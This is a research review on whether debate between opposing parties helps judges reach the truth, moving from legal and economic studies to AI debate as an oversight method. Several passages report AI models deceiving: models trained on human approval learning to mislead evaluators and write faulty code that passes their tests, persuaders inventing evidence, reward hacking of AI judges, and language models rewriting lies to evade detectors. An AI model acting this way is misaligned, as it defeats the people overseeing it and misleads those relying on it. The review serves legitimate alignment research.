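Economists have worked out conditions under which competition between interested parties should bring out the truth. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses people who try to influence a decision maker with verifiable information. These people can withhold facts that hurt their case, but they can't make facts up.

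Suppose a village is deciding whether to buy a private well. A laboratory has tested the water ten times and found it clean in seven tests and polluted in three. The village should buy only if at least nine tests were clean. The owner has all ten certificates and can't forge any, so he shows only the seven clean ones. Villagers who take evidence at face value see seven tests, all clean, and buy the well.

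More careful villagers could protect themselves by treating every missing certificate as a bad one, if they know that there were ten tests and that the owner wants to sell. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may therefore be unnecessary when the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both what matters and what the parties want.

A second speaker helps villagers who lack this knowledge only if that speaker has the evidence the owner is hiding and a reason to show it. An estate agent working on commission would hide the same three certificates as the owner. A neighbour who has copies and wants the sale to fail would show them, and the villagers would then only have to count the certificates.

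This works because either party can always secure the decision that the full facts support by presenting all the evidence. If one party's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that, because the other would present whatever evidence was missing. An unsophisticated decision maker then reaches the same decision as a fully informed one.

The argument depends on both parties having the evidence and on the decision maker understanding it once they see it. Either condition can fail. In the asbestosis trial, for example, the defence called no expert to explain how the disease varies.

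### When parties can lie

Now suppose that the owner and the neighbour can both forge certificates. The owner forges three and shows ten clean results, while the neighbour shows the real results, seven clean and three polluted. If all ten tests had been clean, the neighbour could have forged three polluted results, and the villagers would have seen the same two sets of certificates. So they can't tell a good well from a bad one by comparing the certificates, but they could by calling the laboratory about any one of the three disputed tests.

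Economists call statements "cheap talk" when speakers can lie without penalty and listeners can't check what they say. Many real cases fall between cheap talk and verifiable evidence, because people can lie but face some penalty for it. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested such a case. In each of 30 rounds, two advisers saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". Advisers could report a false number, but they paid more the further it was from the true one.

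In some groups both advisers reported, and in others only one did. On average, adding the second adviser did not make decision makers any better informed, although total spending on lies roughly doubled. Decision makers sometimes trusted false reports and sometimes rejected reports they should have believed. In theory, they could have learned everything they needed with either one adviser or two.

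Other experiments reviewed by Albertazzi and colleagues have mixed results. In two that also concerned a single quantity, consulting a second adviser did not improve decisions. Lai and colleagues (2015) found that in a more complex setting, two advisers conveyed more information than one. Sheth (2021) found that when advisers could stay silent but not lie, competition made them reveal significantly more, though still not everything. Sheth's experiment is the closest to Milgrom and Roberts's case, and its result supports their view that competition can work when parties can't invent evidence.

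### Competing experts on maths problems

The advisers in Albertazzi and colleagues' study reported numbers but could not explain them. *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) compared bare statements with statements backed by reasons, and also tested fines and checks. Its 324 participants, all taking undergraduate classes, had 60 seconds to answer each two-choice maths problem from a college entrance exam. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank without penalty.

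Some participants worked alone. In the other groups, the researchers picked two participants as experts on each problem and showed them the answer. One expert earned 50 cents for each person who then answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other expert had the opposite incentives. Everyone knew that the experts were opponents, but the people answering didn't know which expert was paid for correct answers.

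In the basic version, each expert could only state "a" or "b". Other versions added a fine for lying, or a chance that the researchers would silently replace false statements with true ones. In another version, each expert had three opportunities to give reasons and answer the other's, and participants read the transcript. The table shows how much each version raised the chance of a right answer compared with working alone.

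| Version | Rise in right answers (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | 14 | −0.3 to 27.7 |
| 50% chance of a check | 23 | 7.6 to 38.8 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | 46 | 36.4 to 54.8 |
| Certain check, no fine | 54 | 46.9 to 62.0 |
| $1 fine for every lie | 51 | 42.9 to 59.6 |
| $15 fine for every lie | 56 | 49.5 to 63.0 |
| Exchange of reasons | 44 | 32.8 to 55.5 |

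Boudreau and McCubbins's results only weakly support their conclusion that competition by itself improves decisions. Most of the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth. Participants assumed that experts who agreed were right, which was nearly always true because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. The 14 points in the table match the statistical model that accounts for these cases separately, so they seem to describe what happened when the experts disagreed.

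Even those 14 points may overstate the benefit. The researchers counted blanks as not correct, so people who guessed instead would get more answers right without knowing more. Guessing would not raise their average earnings, because wrong answers cost as much as right ones paid. In the same model, people who heard competing experts earned about 1.5 cents less per problem than people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Debaters with assigned answers always disagree, so this result is the most relevant one for a judge who hears two bare assertions.

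When the experts exchanged reasons, participants earned 13 to 15 cents more per problem than people working alone, even though the experts disagreed every time. The expert with an incentive to lie always lied, and the other always told the truth. The experts had not become more honest, so the improvement must have come from the reasons they gave for their answers.

Fines helped in a different way, by making experts more truthful. Even the $1 fine made experts about 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth, although an expert could gain $5.50 if everyone in a typical group of 11 answered wrongly. The two experts then usually agreed, which left participants much less to judge. Without a fine, the 50% chance of a check had no clear effect on honesty. The fines and checks required the researchers to know the right answers, but supervisors of a more capable AI system may not know them.

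### Who benefits, and on which problems?

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), a second article on these experiments, divides participants by their maths scores on the entrance exam and counts a problem as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone solved it. The table gives estimated earnings per problem in cents. One estimate is slightly above the maximum of 50 because it comes from a statistical model.

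| | Lower maths scores | Higher maths scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competition alone | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Exchange of reasons at $1 each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| $1 fine for every lie | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 fine for every lie | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |

Competition alone did not help people with lower scores, who most needed the help. They were less likely than people with higher scores, who could sometimes do it, to work out the answer themselves and see which expert was lying.

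Reasons helped both groups, but the measured gap between them did not shrink. It was 7 cents when reasons were free and 11 cents when they cost $1, compared with 7 cents among people working alone. Boudreau and McCubbins say that reasons closed the gap, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant, but they measured it less precisely in the smaller groups. The $15 fine left a gap of one cent, which is much better evidence that weaker participants caught up.

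On hard problems, participants earned 12 cents when the experts exchanged reasons and 13 cents when they gave only answers. The comparison slightly favors answers alone, because the experts sometimes both told the truth in that condition but never did when they exchanged reasons. Still, participants earned three times as much on hard problems when there was a $1 fine. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too hard for most people to follow, or that the experts stopped explaining and accused each other of lying.

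A minute is a short time to read an exchange about a hard problem, and debate judges usually have more. But the result fits the earlier evidence that arguments work best on demonstrable problems.

### Better judgement or more doubt?

The maths problems had clear answers, so the researchers could see whether people improved. In a mock trial, a researcher can more easily mistake doubt for better judgement. Suppose 60% of jurors believe an expert with sound research and 60% believe one with flawed research. An opposing expert then reduces belief in the flawed research to 30%. If belief in the sound research stays at 60%, the jurors have become more sensitive to quality. If it also falls to 30%, they have only become more sceptical. A researcher who tested only the flawed research would see the same apparent improvement in both cases.

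Levett and Kovera (2008) avoided this problem by varying both the quality of the research and the reply to it. Members of the public read a trial transcript in which an expert for the defence relied on sound or flawed research. Some read no reply, while others read a reply from a prosecution expert, who either gave standard testimony or addressed the methods behind the defence expert's research.

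Jurors who read testimony from an expert opposing the defence's expert gave more guilty verdicts, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. The opposing expert had produced a scepticism effect, making jurors doubt good and bad testimony alike. Levett notes in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* that there was reason to hope for better, because other research suggests that people can learn to make more sophisticated judgements about scientific quality.

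Kovera's explanation, in an article for the Association for Psychological Science, is that when a second expert disagreed, jurors questioned whether scientists generally accepted the first expert's research, and ended up doubting both experts. But each side in a trial looks for an expert who will support it. If an opposing expert will appear whether the research is good or bad, jurors can't learn anything about its quality from that expert's appearance.

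The same is true in a debate, where one debater has to oppose the other. A judge who doubts both debaters equally may rely on a prior belief or a surface cue.

An opposing expert did help in one later experiment (Jones and Kovera, 2015). The expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and explain why those flaws undermined its conclusions. This made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence. The demonstration may have worked where spoken or written criticism had not because it gave jurors a chain of reasoning to follow.

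### What can cross-examination teach?

A cross-examiner questions the other side's expert directly, so the expert has to respond to specific criticism. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise the problem with a study that lacked a control group. According to Kovera, however, cross-examination did not help jurors notice that a study measured the wrong thing (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999) or that a psychological test was unreliable (Chorn and Kovera, 2019).

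The failures could start with lawyers not noticing the flaws they need to expose. Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, gave 95 lawyers a summary of expert testimony about an intelligence test. She varied whether the test was reliable (gave consistent results) and whether experimenter bias threatened its validity.

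Noticing a flaw and asking about it were evidently separate skills for the lawyers. They rated the unreliable test lower but did not write questions that would expose its poor reliability. They did not rate the research with experimenter bias lower, but some of them wrote questions that would expose the bias.

In Austin's second study, mock jurors watched a videotaped civil trial. Some saw a cross-examination, conducted by either a lawyer or the trial judge, that Austin had written to explain the flaws. It did not help jurors evaluate the test's reliability or validity, so better-prepared lawyers would not have solved the problem.

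Differences in what jurors already know may explain why some experiments succeeded and others failed. Jurors are familiar with the idea of a control group, so a cross-examiner only has to point out that one is missing. They are less familiar with measures of a test's consistency, so the cross-examiner would have to teach the idea and show how it applies to the case. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways, but it fits Jones and Kovera's success with a visual explanation.

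Cross-examination can affect what jurors believe even if it doesn't make them more discerning. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) gave jurors at a county courthouse a hypothetical case that relied on a forensic dentist. Jurors found the dentist less credible when he was cross-examined about the subjectivity of his conclusions and his exposure to potentially biasing information. These are fair criticisms of forensic evidence, but a loss of credibility alone does not show that jurors could tell a biased examiner from a careful one.

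A skilled cross-examiner can also make an honest witness look dishonest. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) built a mathematical model of this risk, in which two opposed parties decide how much information to gather and what to disclose, and a cross-examiner tries to convince the decision maker that the other side is hiding something. Cross-examination makes decisions worse in the model, partly because it too often makes the truth look false and partly because both parties gather less information. More information reaches the decision maker if a party's own advocate can question them again after the cross-examination. This suggests that debaters should have a chance to answer an attack before the judge decides.

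### Does a second side offset an initial bias?

Hearing both sides might also help a decision maker who already leans towards one. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*. They led some participants to expect that the defendant in a legal case had acted unlawfully. Then either one person presented the evidence for both sides, or two people each presented one side. The expectation influenced participants less when they heard two opposing presenters.

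Both formats presented the same evidence, so dividing it between two advocates seems to have mattered. Perhaps people find it harder to dismiss unwelcome evidence when someone is arguing for it. But the researchers had created the bias shortly beforehand, and participants had no personal attachment to it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a debate judge's first guess than about a long-held political or moral belief, which people may defend against any advocate.

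Hearing two opposing presenters may thus make a decision maker more even-handed, but that is not enough to tell a true claim from a false one. An opponent is most useful when they can produce evidence the other side could not have forged, or explain a flaw in terms the decision maker already understands. If they can do neither, the decision maker needs someone to check the disputed claim, and the opponent can at least point out which claim that is.

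## Which findings carry over to debates between AI systems?

Most participants in these experiments judged other people, who had often lied because a researcher asked them to. Debates between AI systems differ in several ways, only some of which should help the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* helps to sort these differences by listing nine features that an experiment should have for its results to apply to AI debate.

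The requirements on the list are a known answer, a plausible falsehood, better-informed debaters, facts the judge can check, no "tells" that give the liar away, a full case too long to fit into the debate, and enough questions and participants for a reliable result. Ideally, the task is also realistic and tests a known bias.

Standard lie-detection experiments have known answers and plausible lies, but they give people almost nothing to check, and the speakers' behaviour can still give them away. Logic puzzles can be checked, but a complete proof takes only a few lines, so people hardly need a debate to solve them. Boudreau and McCubbins's maths experiment comes closer to an AI debate because the experts knew the answer and readers could check their reasoning, although those proofs were also short.

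### Debaters without tells

Irving and Askell built a game in which two people argue about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the picture, but each player may reveal one pixel at the end. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast. An AI system can probably invent details as quickly as it can report real ones.

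AI systems also don't have to sound hesitant. In the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the AI persuaders expressed more conviction in their wording than the human persuaders did, which may be why they were more successful.

Without a human speaker's tells, judges of AI debates should be only slightly less accurate. People correctly classify just 54% of statements as lies or truths when tells are available, and they do about as well from a transcript as from a video.

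AI systems may have verbal tells of their own. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied 150 games between language models of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly wolves and try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Ordinary wolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing doubt than ordinary villagers did. The clearest difference was in emotional emphasis, but it came almost entirely from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"). Given one remark from a wolf and one from a villager, the wolf's would score higher on emphasis about 57% of the time (counting ties as half), which is roughly how often people would pick the liar from two strangers.

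In the game Werewolf, five AI judges identified a speaker's side from a single remark 61–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Cui and colleagues did not check which remarks were false, and wolves and villagers know and want different things. Two debaters with the same information and goal should be harder to tell apart.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared AI and human players in Mafia, a similar game. An AI detector named at least one of the two culprits in 52% of transcripts from AI games and 59% of transcripts from human games. Random guessing would name at least one in about 38% and 40%, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that AI systems deceive better than people, but with 35 AI games and 28 human ones, the gap could easily be due to chance. The transcripts also differed greatly, with AI players averaging 110 words per message and people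 averaging six.

Software might detect signs of lying that people miss. Programs trained to recognise lies in text are right about 74% of the time on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). But the paper's own experiment shows that this advantage is fragile. People and a language model rewrote statements to fool such a program, with up to ten attempts each and feedback after every attempt. The language model made 91% of lies pass as true, compared with 53% for people, and typically reached its best version in two or three attempts.

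The language model made only 4% of true statements look false, compared with 52% for people. The statements were rewritten to fool a program, so the experiment doesn't show that human readers would believe the rewritten lies. But a dishonest debater in training also gets feedback on whether its statements are believed, and its lies could lose the signs that give them away in the same way.

### Knowing that one side is wrong

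People who use a single AI assistant often don't suspect it of having a hidden motive. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested assistants that covertly steered people's choices. In financial decisions, 79–87% of participants considered the manipulative assistants helpful, and only 13–29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, although the researchers had not asked about one. In emotional matters, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators also recognised fewer of a chatbot's ordinary mistakes as its answers became more plausible and fluent.

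A debate judge knows from the start that one answer is false, and the debate can supply the triggers that, according to truth-default theory, make people suspicious. But the main finding of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), stated in its title, suggests that people may wrongly dismiss an AI system that confidently accuses someone of lying. If so, a judge may also dismiss an honest debater's accusation unless it comes with evidence.

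Judges who know that one side is wrong should be slightly more accurate, mainly because this stops them from believing everyone. In lie-detection studies, people who compare a liar with a truth-teller are only about two percentage points more accurate than people who judge a single statement. Suspicion alone may not improve accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told that it intended to persuade them, but they may have become more sceptical of all its arguments, including the good ones.

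### A reply and something to check

An opponent should help more, because it can present evidence that the judge would not have known to ask for. In an experiment by Michael and colleagues with human debaters and consultants, 52% of judges' mistakes in consultancy, where there is no opponent, involved a failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

In 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. Judges also often ended debates too early. A stronger honest debater might explain the evidence better, but its opponent would probably be stronger too.

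A reply helps more when the judge can check what it claims. In the cat-and-dog game, the honest player can narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller areas of the picture until the judge can detect the lie by checking a single pixel. Without that pixel, the judge would have only two conflicting descriptions of the picture. Checkable claims should raise judges' accuracy substantially, provided the judges understand what the check shows.

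### Debaters trained to convince

Training is the difference most likely to make judges less accurate. An ordinary liar gets little practice on any one listener, whereas a debater in training may argue before the same judge, or a model of that judge, thousands of times. Even without such training, a more skilled AI can do more to mislead a judge who hears only one side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which argue without an opponent, and became less accurate as a result.

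Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards models for appearing to be right. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to choose between two answers while able to see the passage, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. For the questions, the reward came from a model of human ratings, based either on similar questions or on general chatbot use. For programs, it came from passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

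| | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar questions | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, ratings of general chatbot use | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but evaluators' approval of wrong answers to the questions rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with the other. Although nobody told them to mislead, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The time limits probably led evaluators to make more errors, but the limits were the same before and after training, so they alone cannot explain the increase.

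Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade an AI juror to convict defendants from historical London trials. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented claims. When the juror initially gave conviction a 10% chance, the models invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after. The average shift in the juror's belief also grew, from 0.37–0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

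The juror was an AI model and heard no defence, so this experiment doesn't show how people would judge a debate. It does give some reason for hope, because the persuader's inventions became easier to recognise as training went on, and an opponent with the same list of evidence might expose many of them. Logical appeals also tended to sway the juror, so a persuader doesn't always have to lie to succeed. Combining guidance on acceptable methods, examples of honest persuasion and penalties for misleading tactics gave the best compromise between honesty and persuasiveness.

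*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether an opponent helps during training. A model answered maths problems while a critic challenged it, and a weaker AI judge decided between them. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes less than a model trained on the judge's ratings without a critic. It learned to exploit weaker judges faster, but an extra round of debate could offset this. But without restrictions on the players, the critic could learn to fool the judge instead of finding real errors. Training should therefore lower judges' accuracy when a persuader is unopposed, but its effect in debate depends on whether the opponent learns to expose falsehoods or to add its own.

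### An amplifier with a threshold

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that could make a judge's verdicts better or worse. A biased judge who is willing to correct the bias once someone points it out could reach better verdicts than they would alone. But if the judge welcomes arguments that confirm the bias, the debaters would learn to supply them, and the verdicts could be worse. They suggest there may be a threshold of ability above which debate improves judgement and below which it makes it worse.

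A simple calculation shows how training could produce such a threshold. Suppose a system starts out defending the true answer half the time, and each round of training multiplies its odds of doing so by the ratio of honest wins to dishonest wins. If the judge picks the honest side in 55% of debates, the odds grow by a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22, each round, and after 20 rounds the system defends the true answer 98% of the time. If the judge picks the honest side in only 45% of debates, the system defends the true answer 2% of the time after 20 rounds.

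Real training would also change the arguments, and therefore how often honesty wins. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition, and warn that the middle region could be wide or that the threshold could vary from question to question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) leaves open whether debate gets worse only gradually as a judge departs from the ideal. It says that debaters might find a "bug" in a human judge, or that a losing debater might complicate the dispute to make the outcome more random.

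If the threshold varies, a good overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose ten kinds of question are equally common, and honest arguments win 80% of debates on nine of them but 40% on the tenth. Honest arguments then win 76% of debates overall, but a system that can tell the kinds apart would learn to lie on the tenth.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

The same problem can arise within a single dispute. Suppose a dispute covers 20 claims, and a judge has a 5% chance of being wrong about each one, independently of the others. The chance that the judge is right about all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one error is about 64%.

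A debate follows only one line of argument. If it ended on a claim picked at random, the judge would be wrong 5% of the time. But a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses would steer towards a claim that the judge gets wrong, and about 64% of disputes contain one. For only 5% of disputes to contain such a claim, the judge would have to be wrong about no more than one claim in 390.

The 64% is the chance that a dispute contains at least one error. For the liar to win, the error must also favour the false answer, the liar must find it, and the opponent must fail to correct it. Errors may also cluster in certain disputes instead of being independent, which would leave more disputes free of errors but make it easier for debaters to learn which topics are vulnerable.

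Training makes an AI system's errors unlikely to be random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimising AI-produced research for human approval concentrates its errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Some of those errors may also look unlike human mistakes, so experience of checking people's work may not help much.

The AI Security Institute raises the same concern about mathematical guarantees for AI systems. A proof may allow for a small share of failures and treat them as random, but a capable model could choose where they occur. One idea under discussion there is to assume that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The debate procedure would then test whether errors on those questions could reverse the answer. If they could, it would report uncertainty instead of a verdict.

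Experiments with fixed answers and debaters that are not trained against the judge mostly measure the judge's average accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. High average accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judge could withstand a debater that searches for the judge's weaknesses.

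### Predictions for human judges

The table lists predictions from the older research and what would count against each one. Some relevant results were already known, so these are not blind forecasts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and Carro and colleagues had tested judges with true and false prior beliefs. The experiment with detective stories had shown that surface cues can sway judges, and Wen and colleagues had shown the danger of training on approval. The predictions are still useful because they cover where debate should fail as well as where it should work.

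| Prediction | Source literature | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| When debaters can show decisive evidence that the judge understands, judges do better than in consultancy and clearly better than 57%. | Research on context in lie detection, and Milgrom and Roberts on verifiable evidence | Repeated experiments with such evidence find accuracy near 57%, or no advantage over consultancy. |
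| When debaters offer only claims that the judge cannot check, accuracy stays below about 60%. | Bond and DePaulo on lie detection, and economic research on cheap talk | Judges who don't already know the answers regularly exceed 70%. |
| Debate helps more on demonstrable problems than on problems whose arguments the judge cannot follow. | Laughlin on groups, and Boudreau and McCubbins on competing experts | Lay judges gain just as much when they cannot follow the decisive argument. |
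| Judges who start with a false belief move towards the truth on average, but remain less accurate than judges who start with a true one. | Guess and Coppock on changing beliefs, and Deans-Browne and colleagues on rating arguments | Debate strengthens false beliefs on average, or starting beliefs make no difference to final accuracy. |
| Surface cues sway judges less when the opponent can point them out. | Cruz and Lombrozo on jargon, and research on persuasion | Cues shift verdicts just as much when the opponent is free to expose them. |
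| General warnings about deception make judges doubt both debaters, while explanations of specific flaws raise sensitivity. | Levett and Kovera, and Jones and Kovera, on opposing experts | General warnings alone help judges separate true answers from false ones. |
| Training only the dishonest debater to win lowers accuracy, and training an honest opponent as well recovers some of the loss. | Research on persuasion, and Wen and colleagues on training for approval | Accuracy holds steady when only the dishonest debater trains, or training the honest opponent recovers nothing. |

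## Do human judges get more answers right after an AI debate?

When researchers report that debate "helps" judges, they may mean that judges did better than they would have with no help, better than they did with a single adviser, or better than a coin toss. One of these claims can be true when the others are false. For example, a judge who improves from 40% to 50% after a debate is still doing no better than a coin toss. A score of 70% is better than a coin toss, but it doesn't show that the debate helped if the judge would have scored 70% without it.

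### OpenAI's physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, with or without a bubble.)

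The team originally planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong, a setup close to what researchers now call consultancy. They dropped this plan for a much harder target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They wanted to see honest debaters win systematically, rather than have only a small statistical advantage.

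Free-form debates did not reliably lead judges to the right answer, even when the judges were able and motivated and spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Some split the problem up in a misleading way, so that each of their claims was true but the claims together suggested the wrong answer.

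The team responded by making debaters choose one disputed claim and spend the next round only on that, repeating this until the judge had just a narrow point to decide. Dishonest debaters then used the 250-character limit on arguments as cover for being vague, and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. So the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. Copies cannot confer, so a liar must either settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting another copy. Human debaters can imitate this in teams of two. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The team found that it seemed to help in practice too.

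It left one problem unsolved. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the wrong step. If they challenge a step at random, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees a failed objection to a sound step. In the debate about counting primes, the honest debater could follow the lie because they knew the right count for each half of the range, but here they don't know which half of the argument to challenge.

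Under the team's rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so the liar would win. Reversing the rule would not help much, because honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too, and a liar could defeat those by claiming there was a flaw without saying where.

### From stories without a benefit to stories with one

Researchers then turned to reading comprehension, where a debater who knows the story can usually find the passage that exposes a lie. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments with hard questions from QuALITY, a test based on long texts. People wrote the arguments, and neither one-turn debates (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*) nor two-turn debates helped judges answer the questions.

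A year later, Michael and colleagues used the same test and found that debate helped. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 25. Some questions were ambiguous, so even a judge who had read the story would probably have scored about 92.5%.

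No judges in this experiment answered without help, but they nearly always began close to 50%, so a coin toss is a fair substitute for an unaided judge. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies under the logarithmic scoring rule. They would have scored −1 by answering 50% at the start and stopping. Scores after consultancies were lower than that partly because judges lost points for extra rounds, and partly because consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

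The two conditions were not perfectly matched, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the first debates, and the pool of participants had changed by then.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer helped judges more than consultancy did. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% if it defended the right one. It also quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated.

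Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a benefit with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech and used the one it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, the whole transcript was limited to 900 words, and software marked genuine quotations. In the main test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

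Khan and colleagues also report that judges with no transcript scored 60%, compared with 88% after a debate. But the 60% comes from a separate run with 24 other questions, so part of the 28-point gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. Difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because accuracy in debates between GPT-4 models stayed between 86% and 92% across several sets of questions.

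Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. This is surprising because conversation helped more than reading in the logic puzzles. Perhaps the judges' questions added little because the opposing debater was already asking them. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations accounted for 67% of wrong verdicts in debates. In consultancy, 74% of wrong verdicts involved a judge who failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

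### Why did the later experiments succeed?

The difference between the two experiments with AI debaters can't be due only to a stronger model. In an early trial, Khan and colleagues used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without choosing among several versions of each speech. Judges still got at least 86% of those debates right, and they did better with debate than with consultancy.

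The number of rounds may have mattered more. Michael and colleagues let judges stop when they liked, and in a quarter of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Khan and colleagues fixed the number at three, partly to prevent this. They also spent weeks improving the debaters' instructions. The questions Khan and colleagues used may have been easier too, since Michael and colleagues left out any that a sentence or two of the story could settle.

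The same point about rounds applies to Parrish and colleagues' null results. In a one-turn debate nobody replies, so the judge has only two speeches to compare. A second turn allows a reply but no answer to that reply. Both successful designs gave debaters longer to respond to each other and gave the judge quotations they could trust. Because these features changed together, the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

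The measure of success also changed. Parrish and colleagues tested whether debate improved accuracy at all, whereas the later experiments mainly tested whether it worked better than consultancy, in which an adviser is wrong half the time. Debate can look good on the second measure simply because consultancy misleads people.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Some human judges got more answers right after an AI debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed 121 factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources. The paper also covers claims about climate change, but only AI models judged those.

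The table shows the share of correct verdicts before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. It beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by five among sceptics, almost entirely because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and raised sceptics' accuracy. The five-point lead could be due to chance.

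A lone consultant was persuasive whether its answer was right or wrong. Consultants with the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and those with the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right. Adding an opponent mostly prevented judges from switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Mainstream judges made that switch in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates.

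Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after debate than after consultancy, though still a weak one. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, was 0.23 after debate and 0.34 after consultancy (lower is better). Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25. After debates, AI models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the human judges.

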